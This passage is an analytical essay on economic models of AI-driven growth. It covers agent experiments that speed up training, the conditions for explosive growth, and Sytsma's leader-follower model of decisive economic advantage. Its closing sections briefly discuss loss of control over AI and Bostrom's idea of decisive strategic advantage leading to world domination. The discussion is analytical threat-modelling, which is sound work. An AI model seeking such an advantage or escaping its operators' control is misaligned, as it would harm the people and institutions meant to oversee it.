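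The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but their gains vanished when METR repeated the measurements. Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon and made training about 1.5% faster. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300 and made training about 1% faster. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for only 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs", but admired one improvement by GPT-5.5, which reorganised how training data reached the chips.

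The newer agents kept finding improvements as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, with each doubling adding roughly the same amount, so the expenditure horizon is not the point at which an agent stops finding improvements. The experiment supports sharply diminishing returns, as in the apple-picking model, but not a fixed limit on what the newer agents could reach.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the cost of human work. If a 1% improvement costs people $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR also left the contributors' spending on chips out of the human cost, while experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs. METR considers its setup wasteful, but doubts that the agents would have found a larger improvement with a cheaper one. The starting code already included some improvements made by AI, which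 probably shortened the horizons, and the test did not measure what people and agents can do together.

The human work needed for each 1% improvement stayed surprisingly steady while training speed roughly doubled, which would put β in the Jones equation near zero. Because β is in the denominator of both of Tadepalli's returns, a value that low across all AI research would make an explosion far more likely. METR doubts that β would stay that low over a wider range.

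The Decoder notes that the experiment did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, and that Anthropic says Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends than Opus 4.8. If a newer agent did not fall behind people at any budget, it would have no expenditure horizon. METR suggests measuring the returns to such an agent's work directly, as economists do for human research.

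## Adding investment, data and the rest of the economy

More capable AI earns more money, which AI companies can spend on chips and data for the next AI system. Formal models that hold compute fixed leave out this feedback loop, which was enough to turn a slowdown into an acceleration in the earlier ten-year example.

### Three loops that must add up to more than 1

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a general condition for explosive growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. The paper models a network of research sectors, where progress in one sector, such as chip design, makes research in the others more productive. Higher output also funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

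Cunningham and colleagues simplify the condition for their own model of AI progress. Write ε(*X*,*Z*) for the percentage by which *X* rises when *Z* alone rises by 1%. As before, *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *C* is capability, *T* is training compute and *E* is experiment compute. *N* is the flow of new discoveries (d*A*/d*t*), *D* is data, *K* is now the inference compute that runs AI researchers, and *Y* is output. β is 1 − ε(*N*,*A*), as in the Jones equation. Progress accelerates if

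ε(*N*,*C*) × ε(*C*,*A*) / β  +  ε(*Y*,*C*) × [ε(*C*,*T*) + ε(*C*,*D*)]  +  ε(*C*,*A*) × ε(*Y*,*C*) × [ε(*N*,*E*) + ε(*N*,*K*)] / β  >  1

The first term is the research loop from earlier sections, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and so speed up discovery. In the second, greater capability raises output, which pays for more training compute and data, and these raise capability directly. If this second loop were strong enough, it could sustain an acceleration even if algorithms never improved. In the third, the extra output pays for experiments and for running more AI researchers.

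The following values are invented.

| Elasticity | Effect of a 1% increase | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ε(*N*,*A*) | Existing efficiency on discovery | 0.6 (so β is 0.4) |
| ε(*N*,*C*) | Capability on discovery | 0.3 |
| ε(*C*,*A*) | Efficiency on capability | 0.8 |
| ε(*C*,*T*) | Training compute on capability | 0.8 |
| ε(*C*,*D*) | Data on capability | 0.2 |
| ε(*Y*,*C*) | Capability on output | 0.2 |
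| ε(*N*,*E*) | Experiment compute on discovery | 0.4 |
| ε(*N*,*K*) | Inference compute on discovery | 0.2 |

The research loop contributes 0.3 × 0.8 / 0.4 = 0.60, which is below 1, so progress slows down if chips and data are fixed. The loop through training compute and data adds 0.2 × (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.20, and the loop through experiments and AI researchers adds 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.4 + 0.2) / 0.4 = 0.24. The total is 1.04, which is above 1, so progress accelerates, although none of the three loops could sustain an acceleration alone.

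The condition assumes that 1% more output leads to 1% more new chips and data. But the price of chips may rise as AI companies buy more of them, or a company may have the money for a data centre but nowhere to build it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If 1% more output led to only 0.8% more chips and data, the two economic loops would shrink to 0.16 and 0.19, and the total would be 0.95.

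### An acceleration can take a century

A total of 1.04 means the growth rate will rise, but it doesn't determine how fast. Elasticities are ratios of percentages, so they contain no unit of time. If every process in the example ran at a tenth of the speed, the total would still be 1.04.

Suppose that algorithmic efficiency starts out growing at 100% a year. With chips and data fixed, its growth rate would fall to 38% after ten years. The table shows what happens with all three loops, for different effects of capability on output. (Chips never wear out in these calculations, and chips and data start out growing at about 19% to 25% a year, the rate at which all the growth rates rise in step.)

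| Extra output from 1% more capability | Sum of the three loops | Growth rate of efficiency after 10 years | Time until efficiency becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.04 | 110% a year | 106 years |
| 0.25% | 1.15 | 157% a year | 27.5 years |
| 0.3% | 1.26 | 286% a year | 15 years |

In the top row, the growth rate takes about 53 years to double, so over a single decade it would be hard to distinguish from steady growth. Adding a tenth of a percentage point to one elasticity brings the infinity forward by about 90 years, so a modeller who knows that elasticity only roughly may be able to predict that progress will accelerate but not usefully forecast when. The infinities themselves are no more credible here than in the earlier examples.

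### Whose output pays for the chips?

Cunningham and colleagues point out that *Y* can stand for the GDP of a whole economy or the revenue of one AI company. The evidence on the two is very different. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. A loop through GDP would therefore have been very weak so far. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years.

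AI companies' revenue, by contrast, has grown about threefold a year. A rough calculation suggests that the loop through revenue could be strong. Anthropic took at most 17 months to gain the 16 index points in the earlier calibration. At threefold a year, revenue would have risen less than fivefold in that time, or a little under 10% per point. The calibration's elasticity of capability to training compute is 6.5, and multiplying the two gives a training loop of about 0.6. With the calibration's research loop of 0.56, the total is about 1.2, before counting the third loop.

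That total assumes that better AI caused all the growth in revenue. Some of the growth surely came from customers who were still discovering what older models could do. If better AI caused half of it, the two loops would add up to about 0.9, and the third loop might or might not raise the total to 1. The 0.56 is also probably too high, since it relies on staff judging their own productivity. So we can't tell from the data whether the total is above or below 1, but they do suggest that a model without revenue could get the answer wrong.

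Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' budgets, which pay for the chips, come largely from investors betting on future revenue. They suggest measuring how much a given improvement in AI adds to a company's budget, counting both sales and fundraising. Investment lets the loop run faster than customers' payments alone would allow, but the loop could stop if investors lost confidence, even while AI kept improving.

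The size of the economy also limits how much anyone can spend on computing. In 2024, the United States spent about $0.5 trillion on information processing equipment, or less than 2% of its GDP, according to Trammell and Korinek. If that spending doubled every year and GDP stayed the same, it would exceed GDP after six years. Cheaper and better chips would let computing power keep growing for longer than spending, but a modeller who takes the growth of chips as given should still check that the economy in the model could pay for it.

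### Data from research and data from the world

Data enter the condition as training compute does, but they are harder to model because they come from different sources. Trammell and Korinek argue that raising productivity may require learning by doing as well as research. In their example, AI advanced quickly once developers found ways to use the data already on the internet, but further advances might require data on what people learn at work. Such data would grow only as fast as the economy, so they would eventually run short no matter how many brilliant AI researchers there were.

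Other data come from AI development itself. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. They think better filtering of the data for a model's initial training probably gives a one-time boost. But the data and practice environments used in later training may be easier to produce in quantity, and AI could help design them. They also cite an opposing view that data won't become a bottleneck, based on estimates that most algorithmic progress has reduced the amount of data models need.

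Splitting *D* in two would therefore help. AI researchers could produce more practice problems in mathematics or programming as fast as they could run and check them, so this part of *D* belongs in the research loop. Data on how a hospital or factory works would accumulate only as fast as the hospital or factory operates, so this part belongs in the loop that runs through output. It would hardly grow in a takeoff lasting a few months. Modellers have little evidence for calibrating either part, because AI companies publish almost nothing about their spending on data.

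### A model that chooses its own investment

The three-loop condition treats the share of output that an economy invests as given. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, determines investment within the model. It has three modules. The first turns spending on chips, chip factories and research into effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The second turns effective compute into automation by increasing the share of tasks that AI can do and the amount of AI labour available for each task. The third turns automation into output, part of which is reinvested in AI.

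An imaginary planner decides how much to save and how to divide investment between AI and everything else, so as to maximise the present value of people's consumption. The model also determines how compute is divided between training and running AI. The planner faces adjustment costs, the extra expense of expanding quickly.

In a common textbook formula for adjustment costs, a country with 100 units of chips pays *I* + *I*²/100 to add *I* units. Adding 10 units costs 11 and adding 100 costs 200, so growing ten times as fast costs about 18 times as much. A planner would therefore spread the expansion over several years. Adjustment costs of this form slow an acceleration but don't prevent it. They leave the sum of the three loops at 1.04, because a country with ten times as many chips can add ten times as many at the same price per unit. A permanently scarce input, such as land, could prevent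 an acceleration, and *GATE* lets users add one.

By default, the model's planner has perfect foresight. Epoch AI expects that uncertainty about the returns to AI would discourage investment and so slow automation, and users can add investors who update their beliefs as they see results. Another option makes the planner ignore some of the benefits that research brings to others, so it invests too little in AI.

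*GATE* omits data, which its documentation lists among its limitations, and treats algorithmic progress as equally useful at every scale of compute. Epoch AI also modeled a planner instead of competing companies to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets work, which is reasonable for studying growth. But a company racing a rival may invest far more than the planner would, and the model can't be used to study how capabilities concentrate among developers.

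### Weak links and the 13% threshold

Explosive growth might require little automation. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary of their research for a wider audience, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate that growth would become explosive if AI took over 13% of the tasks in every sector. Taking over 8% would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating a task in producing final goods. In one simulation, AI takes over all of software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere, and output becomes infinite within six years.

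These results assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, which rules out bottlenecks. If AI does 13% of the tasks at that elasticity, 1% more AI labour adds 0.13% to output, however much AI labour there already is. At an elasticity of 0.5, it also adds 0.13% at first, but once AI labour has grown a hundredfold, another 1% adds only about 0.0015%, and the economic loop has almost vanished. Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening" and consider such bottlenecks important. They also show that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Tadepalli's model of research similarly requires the share of tasks that only people can do to shrink quickly.

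Charles Jones is the best-known advocate of the view that such weak links will restrain growth. He makes the case in *AI and Our Economic Future* and in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, which he wrote with Christopher Tonetti in 2026. If tasks have an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and AI makes some of them free and unlimited, the effect on output depends on whether the workers who used to do those tasks move to the others.

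| Share of the economy that becomes free | Output if inputs to the other tasks stay fixed | Output if workers move to the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The middle column is 1 divided by the share that isn't free, and the last column is the square of that number, which follows from a formula in Trammell and Korinek. The two columns correspond to the extreme cases in *GATE*, in which displaced workers either leave the workforce for good or move smoothly to the remaining tasks.

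Making 2% of the economy free adds only about 2% to output if the other inputs stay fixed, even though the supply of those goods is now unlimited. But once 90% is free, freeing another 2% raises output by a quarter, from 10 to 12.5 times the starting level. Under weak links, gains are therefore small for a long time and very large near the end. A modeller will miss the large gains by extrapolating from the early ones, or expect them far too soon by assuming that the last tasks are as easy to automate as the first.

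### Would innovation go to the bottlenecks?

According to Dominic Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Jones and Tonetti's model suggests that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Coey finds the model very reasonable for measuring how much automation contributed to past growth, but doubts that it will change the minds of people who expect AI to transform the economy soon.

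One of his objections is that new ideas in the model raise productivity on every task through a single stock of knowledge. In reality, companies would direct their research at the worst bottleneck, because improving it would be most profitable. This would speed up growth if research could relieve the bottlenecks, but it may not be able to relieve some of them. Companies have always tried to raise productivity in slow-growing industries, and the historical data Jones and Tonetti used to calibrate their model already include the results of those efforts. The objection would reverse their conclusion only if AI were much better than people at improving the tasks on which people have made the least progress.

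Coey also objects that the model doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas. Improvements to language models and to dishwashers add to the same stock of ideas, although only the former help to produce more AI researchers. Such a model can't represent AI improving itself, whatever its parameter values. This seems the stronger objection, and Davidson and colleagues partly answer it by giving software and hardware research their own sectors.

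Coey suggests adding digital workers as a third input alongside capital and human labour, with its own investment, because human labour grows slowly and this slows growth the most in the model. He would also let AI and people work on a task together. In Jones and Tonetti's model, capital can only replace workers on a task, whereas an AI assistant might make a nurse or a builder more productive at the tasks that limit output. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* does not include a model with these changes, and Coey admits that building one is much harder than suggesting them.

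### AI research could accelerate while output does not

Weak links concern how capability affects output. A separate problem is that the acceleration may be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues model this by splitting capability into a narrow kind, which helps to find better algorithms, and a broad kind, which helps to produce goods and services. Only narrow capability feeds back into research, and it can accelerate under the same condition as before, whatever happens to broad capability.

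Broad capability accelerates only if better algorithms keep improving it at a sufficient rate. Suppose the total elasticity of discovery to efficiency is 1.2, so efficiency accelerates, but each 1% rise in efficiency cuts the elasticity of broad capability to efficiency by 0.3%. Cunningham and colleagues call this −0.3 a superelasticity. Broad capability accelerates if the sum of the total elasticity and the superelasticity is above 1. Here the sum is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, so its growth slows. Each time efficiency doubles, efficiency grows 15% faster than before, but a given percentage rise in efficiency raises broad capability by 19% less, so broad capability grows 7% more slowly.

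AI capability could accelerate in narrow areas but not broadly if AI surpassed people at optimising algorithms but lacked the data to learn less clearly defined work. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI could then solve famous problems in mathematics and find new materials while messier fields changed slowly. The acceleration could also spread to other kinds of work, for instance if narrow AI discovered algorithms that learn from very little data.

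The distinction also matters for the economic loops. If customers pay for broad capability, a narrow acceleration brings in little money for chips. In the example with a total of 1.04, the effect of capability on output would fall towards zero, leaving only the 0.60 from research, so a narrow acceleration would have to sustain itself mostly through research. A model with a single *C* may therefore overstate the revenue that progress in AI research brings in.

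### Automating production and automating research

Trammell and Korinek study the automation of production and of research separately before combining them. When machines can do all the work of production, they can build more machines. Output then grows exponentially even if technology doesn't improve, and faster if it does. Scarce land slows this growth, but it can still be fast. If land earns 5% of income and machines can do everything else, technological progress of 1% a year produces growth of 20% a year, compared with about 1.5% in an economy where capital earns a third of income.

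If research alone is automated, output still depends on human workers, so growth becomes explosive only if λ is above β in the Jones equation. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that λ/β is about one-third for the whole economy. With that value and a population growing by 1% a year, automating research raises long-run growth only from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

But there could be a burst of rapid growth on the way. They estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million researchers, roughly as many as the world has now. Returns may also be higher in the fields that matter for AI. Semiconductor research has had returns of about 5, assuming it didn't benefit from progress elsewhere. And a temporary burst might become permanent if it led to machines that could also automate production.

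The profit motive could slow research, an effect that models with a planner leave out. A company recovers the cost of an innovation while its product is the best available. If innovations came faster and faster, each new product would lose its lead almost at once, and companies would have less reason to pay for the next innovation. In some of the growth models that Trammell and Korinek review, automating research therefore does not raise the growth rate. This argument is weaker for an AI company that uses its discoveries to improve its own next model, since it benefits from them even if it never sells them.

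Automating production and automating research also strengthen each other. Let α be the elasticity of output to capital, and ξ the elasticity of technological progress to the capital used in research. With a fixed population, growth becomes explosive if ξ/(1 − α) is greater than β. If ξ is 0.4, β is 0.7 and α is one-third, the left side is 0.6 and growth slows down. If machines take over enough production tasks to raise α to one-half, the left side rises to 0.8 and growth explodes, even though nothing about research has changed.

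## Modelling whether a lead grows or shrinks

A model of concentration must include at least two developers or countries, because explosive growth does not by itself concentrate capability. If two countries accelerate together, each keeps its share of the world economy.

A first way to tell whether a lead grows or shrinks is to run a model of one developer twice, from different starting points. In the earlier example, chips are fixed and one percent more algorithmic efficiency gives 0.8% more discovery. A leader that starts with twice the follower's efficiency is then only 1.3 times as efficient after ten years. If one percent more efficiency instead gives 1.2% more discovery, the lead grows from 2 times to 7 times in three years. So if the two developers never affect each other, the same threshold determines whether progress speeds up and whether the lead grows.

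But developers do affect each other. Followers narrow the lead by copying, buying and stealing what leaders invent, while leaders widen it by earning money and experience that followers lack. A model of concentration has to include both effects and their relative strength.

### Gaps between a leader and a follower

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, by the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma (2026), models a leader and a follower, each of which can be a country or a group of countries. The model tracks the gaps between the two instead of their separate paths. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means parity, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much.

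There are four gaps that change over time: in technology (*x*), meaning how good the AI is; in deployment (*z*), meaning how much AI labour the economy uses; in hardware (*h*); and in ordinary capital (*k*), such as factories and other machines. Together they determine the gap in income per person, *y*:

*y* = 0.3*k* + 0.7(*x* + *z*)

Three equations describe how the first three gaps change once any initial head start is over:

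d*x*/d*t* = *p* × (the smaller of *z* and *h*) − *c*_x × *x*

d*z*/d*t* = *q* × *x* − *c*_z × *z* − *s* × (any excess of *z* over *h*)

d*h*/d*t* = *m* × *y* − *c*_h × *h*

In the first equation, using AI widely produces data and experience that improve it, with strength *p*. The technology gap also closes at the rate *c*_x as knowledge spreads. If AI improves itself strongly enough, *c*_x is negative and the gap widens even without the feedback from deployment. In the second equation, better AI is worth using more widely, with strength *q*, and the deployment gap closes at the rate *c*_z as the follower adopts AI too. The last term in that equation slows deployment when deployment gets ahead of hardware. In the third equation, a richer leader invests more in hardware, with strength *m*, and the hardware gap closes at the rate *c*_h as the follower catches up.

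Sytsma sets the direct effect of hardware on technology to zero, so hardware in this model only runs AI deployed in the economy. The model leaves out the compute used to train new models and test research ideas, although a lead in either could matter as much as a lead in deployment compute.

### A widening gap without self-improving AI

Suppose hardware is plentiful. Sytsma shows that the gaps then close if

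*p* × *q* < *c*_x × *c*_z

as long as *c*_x and *c*_z add up to more than zero. In words, the technology and deployment gaps must feed each other less strongly than they close. If the left side is larger, any lead widens without limit, a case that Sytsma calls the development flywheel. If AI improves itself and *c*_x is negative, the right side is negative too, so the lead always widens.

To see why the condition involves products, suppose both gaps close at 0.14 a year, which halves them every five years, and both cross-feedbacks are 0.1. A technology gap of 1 can sustain a deployment gap of 0.1/0.14, or 0.71, which can sustain a technology gap of only 0.71 × 0.1/0.14, or 0.51. The lead therefore shrinks by about half each time the effect passes from technology to deployment and back. If both cross-feedbacks are 0.2, a technology gap of 1 instead becomes one of about 2.

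At 0.1 the gaps shrink by 4% a year, and at 0.2 they grow by 6% a year and double in about 12 years. The lead then feeds on itself even though AI does not improve itself and knowledge keeps spreading to the follower. The table starts with a leader whose income is 1.5 times the follower's. (It assumes that the technology and deployment gaps begin equal and that capital adjusts at once.)

| Strength of each cross-feedback | Yearly change in the gaps | Leader's income after 20 years, relative to the follower's |
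|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −4% | 1.2 times |
| 0.14 | 0 | 1.5 times |
| 0.2 | +6% | 3.8 times |
| 0.25 | +11% | 39 times |
| 0.3 | +16% | 21,000 times |

Because the gaps are logarithms, doubling a gap squares the ratio, so a small change in the cross-feedbacks can turn a modest lead into an absurdly large one. The bottom row depends on the equations staying the same however far apart the two economies are, so it is not a forecast.

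### Slow capital

In Sytsma's model, capital can adjust quickly or slowly. With fast capital, investors immediately build whatever the new technology makes profitable, so *k* and the income gap both equal *x* + *z*. With slow capital, *k* moves towards *y* only as fast as old capital wears out, which is 7% to 12% a year. A new technological lead then produces 70% of its eventual effect on income immediately and the rest over many years.

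In the example where the lead grows by 6% a year and capital wears out at 10% a year, the capital gap settles at 54% of the combined technology and deployment gap. In the long run, the income gap reaches any given size about two and a half years later than it would if capital adjusted quickly. The lead still grows by 6% a year, because slow capital affects how the lead turns into income, not how technology and deployment reinforce each other. A rival's slow investment therefore gives a follower some extra time, but the follower has to change something else in that time to stop the lead from growing.

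### Scarce hardware

When hardware is scarce, the leader can use only as much AI as its hardware can run, and the route from better technology to wider use is blocked. The lead can still grow by another route, in which income pays for hardware, hardware allows more deployment, and deployment improves the technology. The gaps then widen if

*p* × *m* > *c*_x × (*c*_h − *m*)

and the same threshold follows from Sytsma's equations for slow capital.

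Suppose *p* stays at 0.2 and the hardware gap also closes at 0.14 a year. If *m* is 0.03, the gaps shrink by about 5% a year, so scarce hardware makes a lead shrink that would otherwise grow. The lead widens once *m* exceeds about 0.058. At 0.1, hardware keeps up with deployment exactly and the lead grows by 6% a year, as it did when hardware was plentiful. Sytsma describes the leader's hardware as a moat in such cases, since the follower earns too little to build the hardware it lacks.

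Sytsma matches the value 0.003 to spending a few tenths of a percent of GDP on AI infrastructure, and 0.1 to a wartime mobilisation of 10% of GDP. On that scale, the threshold in the example is about 6% of GDP. Whether a chip shortage restrains the leader therefore depends on a political choice as well as technology.

The hardware term can miss a shortage, however, because it compares the gap in desired deployment with the gap in hardware, rather than each side's hardware with its needs. Suppose the leader wants to run ten million AI workers and has hardware for five million, while the follower wants to run two million and has hardware for one million. Each side has only half the hardware it needs, but both gaps are fivefold, so the model treats hardware as plentiful. A modeller studying chip shortages would have to track each side's hardware separately.

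### Diffusion that strengthens as the gap grows

The model treats the rates at which gaps close as constant, but diffusion might well become stronger as the lead grows, because a follower far behind has more to copy. Sytsma notes that the gap would then become very large but stay finite, rather than grow without limit.

The final size of the gaps depends on how quickly diffusion strengthens as they grow. In an example that again uses cross-feedbacks of 0.2, each closing rate is 0.14 when the two sides are level and rises by 0.02 for every unit of its own gap. The gaps stop growing when the closing rates reach 0.2, at a gap of 3 in both technology and deployment. The leader's technology is then 20 times as good, and its income about 400 times as high. If each closing rate rises by 0.06 per unit instead, the gaps stop at 1, and the leader's income ends up about 7 times as high.

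All three versions look the same near parity, and all fail the condition for closing the gap. The condition shows whether a small lead will grow, but not whether it will end in dominance. Anyone who claims that a lead will end in dominance also needs evidence on diffusion at large gaps, which data from close rivals cannot provide.

### Four thousand simulations

Since nobody knows the parameters, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, each time drawing every uncertain parameter independently and uniformly from a range. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which an extra push increased its lead in technology, deployment and hardware. At the strongest setting, a 24-month push makes the leader about seven times as good in each. Sytsma did 500 runs for each combination of head start and fast or slow capital, each simulating 20 years.

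A run counts as showing a decisive economic advantage if the equations make gaps between the leader and the follower widen. Sytsma also counted the runs in which the leader became 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster.

| Head start | Gaps close, fast capital | Gaps close, slow capital | 100-fold income gap, fast capital | 100-fold income gap, slow capital |
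|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

About a fifth of runs converged regardless of the head start, as expected, because the head start does not appear in the conditions for closing the gap. A longer head start and faster capital made extreme gaps more common because more of the widening leads had time to reach 100-fold.

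The remaining runs, about 28% of the total, count as decisive even though the lead did not reach 100-fold. On average, the leader in these runs was only 1.3 times as rich as the follower after 20 years. Sytsma defines a decisive advantage as one that the follower cannot undo on strategically relevant timescales, but the test for classifying runs does not account for time. Many people would hesitate to call a 30% lead after two decades decisive, even if it was still growing.

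Of the 2,024 runs that reached 100-fold, 1,942 included AI that improves itself. The loop through income and hardware drove another 80, and the development flywheel drove 2. Sytsma concludes that an intelligence explosion is sufficient for a decisive economic advantage but not necessary. That is true of the model, but extreme dominance without self-improving AI was rare. Going by the ranges, about 2,500 runs had self-improving AI, and about 78% of them reached 100-fold, compared with about 5% of the other 1,500 or so. The runs with self-improving AI took about ten years on average to reach 100-fold, and the others usually took longer.

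### How much the ranges decide

The shares in the table measure how much of the chosen range leads to each outcome, which can be checked without a simulation. Sytsma drew both cross-feedbacks from 0 to 1 because nobody has data on them. The strongest damping the ranges allow is a closing rate of 0.30 for technology and 0.36 for deployment, which multiply to 0.108. Two numbers drawn evenly from 0 to 1 have a product below 0.108 about 35% of the time (0.108 × (1 − ln 0.108) ≈ 0.35). So with plentiful hardware and fast capital, at least 65% of draws diverge even under the strongest damping. If the cross-feedback ranges had stopped at 0.3 instead of 1, no draw would have diverged under that damping.

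The range for technology has a similar effect. It runs from closing at 0.30 a year to widening at 0.50 a year, so five draws in eight have self-improving AI and diverge whatever the other parameters are. Over all the published ranges, about 95% of draws diverge if hardware is plentiful and about 80% if it is scarce. The second figure nearly matches the simulations, in which most fast-growing leads soon run into the hardware limit. The result that a fifth of runs converged therefore depends on the ranges chosen, and is no reason to think the chance of convergence is one in five. Sytsma presents the runs as a map of what could happen and does not claim that they give this probability.

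The 0.50 at the top of the technology range is also doubtful. Sytsma bases it on Eth and Davidson's work on software. Software doubles every six months, or improves by 1.4 log points a year, and automated research makes this four times as fast. Half of the extra progress counts towards the technology gap, and a quarter of that stays with the leader, which gives 3 × 1.4 × ½ × ¼, or about 0.5. But this is the speed at which the leader would pull ahead, in log points a year, while the model's parameter is the speed per log point of existing gap. The two are equal only when the gap is one log point, meaning the leader's technology is already 2.7 times as good. Using 0.5 as the parameter therefore makes the gap grow exponentially, when a constant speed would widen it linearly.

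### Acting once the leader is five times as rich

Sytsma then restarted the runs that reached 100-fold from the moment the leader became five times as rich, adding a policy against the leader. "Full-stack denial" combines controls on advanced chips with limits on supply chains and infrastructure. At medium strength it cuts *p* and *m* by a fifth, tightens the hardware bottleneck by 40%, and raises the closing rates of technology and hardware by 0.04 and 0.02 a year. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards, procurement rules and similar measures to limit where the leader can sell its AI. It cuts *q* by a fifth and *p* by a tenth, and makes the deployment gap close slightly faster. The table shows how often each policy kept the gap below 100-fold until year 20.

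| Policy | Strength | With self-improving AI | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works much better without self-improving AI. Where strong denial failed to prevent the 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 6.9 years without self-improving AI and 1.3 years with it.

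The low success rates in the third column depend heavily on how large Sytsma assumed the policies' effects to be. The three strengths of denial reduce the self-reinforcement of technology by 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 a year. Self-reinforcement in the simulations ranged up to 0.50, so these policies could cancel it in only 4%, 8% and 12% of the original draws with self-improving AI, which is close to the success rates. A policy that cut self-reinforcement by 0.3 would have looked far more effective, and the model does not show which size is realistic. The last column is based on only about 80 runs.

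Sytsma concludes that when a follower acts matters more than how forcefully it acts. This fits the runs with self-improving AI, where strong denial succeeded about a quarter of the time if the follower acted early. It fits the other runs less well, because in those runs strong denial worked about equally well at any of the earlier starting points, while going from weak to strong denial tripled the success rate.

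Neither policy costs the follower anything in the model. To deny its rival hardware, a country with a fifth of the rival's income per person would also have to control something the rival needs, such as a step in chipmaking.

### When people and AI need each other

Sytsma's main assumption is that AI labour can perfectly replace human labour, so people are no longer a bottleneck in production. In an appendix, Sytsma replaces this assumption with the formula for weak links and concludes that imperfect substitution does not necessarily prevent a decisive economic advantage. Sytsma argues that human labour limits the effect of AI only while there is little AI labour, and that this limit disappears as AI labour becomes dominant.

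That is correct only if AI and people are substitutes. If they are complements, extra AI labour adds less and less as it becomes plentiful, as in the earlier examples of weak links. For example, if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and the follower has as much AI labour as human labour, even unlimited AI labour gives the leader at most twice the follower's effective labour per person. This limits the deployment gap. Without self-improving AI, it also limits the technology gap, because deployment keeps that gap open.

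The assumption is therefore crucial in Solow's sense. With perfect or even fairly good substitutes, the flywheel can run for a long time, but if some tasks still need people, it can stop while the lead is modest. Even then, self-improving AI could widen the technology gap, and Sytsma assumes that better technology also makes human labour more productive.

### Trade, transfer and loss of control

The model leaves out trade between the two sides. The follower could buy AI services from the leader, and might then share in the gains but lose the incentive to develop its own. The model represents foreign investment, licensing, migration and imitation through fixed closing rates. Sytsma lists these omissions, along with sudden breakthroughs and new alliances. Each could change whether the lead grows by altering a closing rate or a feedback.

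Fixed closing rates also make it hard to judge what happens when a follower catches up in only one area. In a blog post also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek to argue that cheaper methods can close a capability gap without closing the gaps in deployment or infrastructure. Yet in the formal model, a deployment gap without a technology gap halves within two to eight years. If existing customers and data centres protect a lead for longer than that, the range for *c*_z is too high.

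Sytsma also leaves out loss of control, because it assumes that AI reliably does what its operators want. If the leader could not control its most capable systems, we could not infer its power from the size of its lead. Unlike the earlier omissions, this is what Musgrave calls a domain assumption, so the results apply only to worlds in which developers have solved the control problem.

### Decisive economic and strategic advantage

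The older idea of a decisive strategic advantage comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarises his argument that a faster takeoff makes such an advantage more likely, because even if a second project begins its takeoff before the first has finished, it may be far behind when the first reaches superintelligence.

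Saying that the leader has a decisive economic advantage is a weaker claim. It means that having more resources lets the leader widen its lead, and Sytsma leaves open whether the leader could or would turn that lead into military or political power. Population size matters here because income in the model is per person. If the leader has a tenth of the follower's population, a 100-fold gap in income per person is only a tenfold gap in total output.

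Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives the case against decisive leads in a guest contribution to Grace's summary. He argues that new technologies usually spread worldwide. A small group with better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its advantage outweighs its small size, and it usually gains more by selling its technology than by keeping it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought unlikely. A model with two sides cannot test this argument, because it contains no third parties to buy the technology, copy it or join a coalition against the leader. In Sytsma's model, the follower also can never overtake the leader if it starts behind in everything.

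A third position is that an economy could achieve dominance by growth alone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* points out that countries growing at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes. If growth rates keep rising for long enough, the country that starts first could eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone. Forethought adds that this would happen only if the country tried hard to achieve it.

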